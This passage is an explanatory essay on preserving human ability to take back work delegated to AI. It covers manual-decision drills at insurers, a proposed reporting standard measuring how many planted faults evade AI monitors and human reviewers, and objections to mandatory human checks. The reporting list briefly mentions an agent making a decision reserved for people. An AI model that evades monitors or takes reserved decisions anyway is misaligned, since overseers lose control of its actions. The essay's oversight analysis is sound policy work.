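An organisation can practise working without the machine to find out whether people could take over its decisions again. The US Navy dropped training in navigation by the stars in the 2000s, and its academy began teaching the basics again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The academy needed only a few hours of class time, but it acted while many older officers still knew how to navigate by the stars.

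Suppose the claims office has 20 handlers and receives 1,200 claims a day. One day in twenty, each handler decides 15 claims from the file alone instead of signing 60 drafts. She then completes 1,155 claims over twenty days instead of 1,200, so the office needs one extra handler to keep up. The insurer can include a few old claims whose correct outcome it already knows, to check how many she gets right.

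The drill would also show the office what happens if the software fails, so that it could plan for it. Together, the 20 handlers could decide only 300 claims a day by hand, a quarter of the total. If a fifth of the claims are serious, as in the earlier example, the handlers could decide all 240 of those and let most of the small ones wait.

Nobody knows whether a drill one day a month is enough to maintain a claims handler's judgement. An insurer might announce the drill in advance and assign its best handlers to it. Insurers that skipped the drill could save the extra salary, so a regulator would probably have to require it of all of them.

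### A reporting standard for AI companies

Outsiders can't tell whether AI companies could take back the work they have delegated, because each company chooses what to publish. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre to set a common standard. Companies would report, among other things:

- the share of planted faults that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers
- the time between an agent's action and a monitor's flag, between the flag and a human review, and between the review and a fix
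- how independently agents do each kind of research task, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous)
- how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking anyone
- which decisions the company reserves for people, and how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals for them
- any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

Companies would have to report separately any line of research in which AI already leads every task, because an overall average can hide it. A government could also learn from review times that human reviewers can't keep up. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years, although a company could probably speed up in an emergency. American regulators already require medical laboratories to test samples without being told the correct results, and can penalise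 laboratories that do badly.

The companies would pay for the tests, and governments would have to hire people who could understand the results. Pistillo and colleagues want independent examiners to check the reports, since a company could otherwise plant only easy faults. A company could also keep its list of reserved decisions very short. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones. An honest report would give a government the information it needs to step in, but would not by itself stop a company from delegating more.

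### The case against mandatory human steps

Critics of these rules can point to harm from waiting. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, more than nine in ten doctors said that having to get an insurer's approval delays necessary care. Doctors dislike this paperwork, so they may overstate its effects. A trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area provides stronger evidence. Software looked for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerted the medical team by phone within minutes. Patients who needed a clot removed began treatment about 11 minutes sooner, and brain tissue dies with every minute of delay. A rule requiring a human to read the scan before the software sent an alert would have lost some of that time.

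Requiring a human check can also delay payments. If the law required a half-hour check of all 1,200 daily claims, the office would need 80 handlers instead of 20. With only 20, the queue would grow by 900 customers a day. If the software's error rate fell to 0.5 per cent, each check would cost $20 more than it saved. The rule would then waste $24,000 a day, and customers would eventually pay for it in higher premiums.

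People also add errors. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and people tended to make the results worse when the AI system was better than they were. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that adding a person improves a decision, although a person who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent a rare disaster.

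Compliance can also favour large firms. If a programme of planted errors and drills costs $600,000 a year, an insurer with 300,000 claims pays $2 a claim and one with 10,000 pays $60. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the GDPR affected companies that supply technology to websites when it took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors and were more likely to drop small ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were strictest.

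These objections are strongest against a rule that requires the same human check for every decision. Lawmakers can avoid much of the delay by letting machines approve requests and requiring people to review only refusals, as California's law does. In 2025 American health insurers also promised that by 2027 they would give at least 80 per cent of their electronic approvals in real time, and that medical professionals would continue to review refusals made on clinical grounds.

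A regulator could also set a standard for results and let insurers choose how to meet it. It might require every insurer to catch 60 per cent of planted errors, and let small insurers share the cost of a testing service. This would avoid making a tired person do a job that a machine does better. But an insurer could meet the standard with a second AI system and no claims handlers, so the regulator would still need the drills if it wanted people to be able to take over the decisions again.
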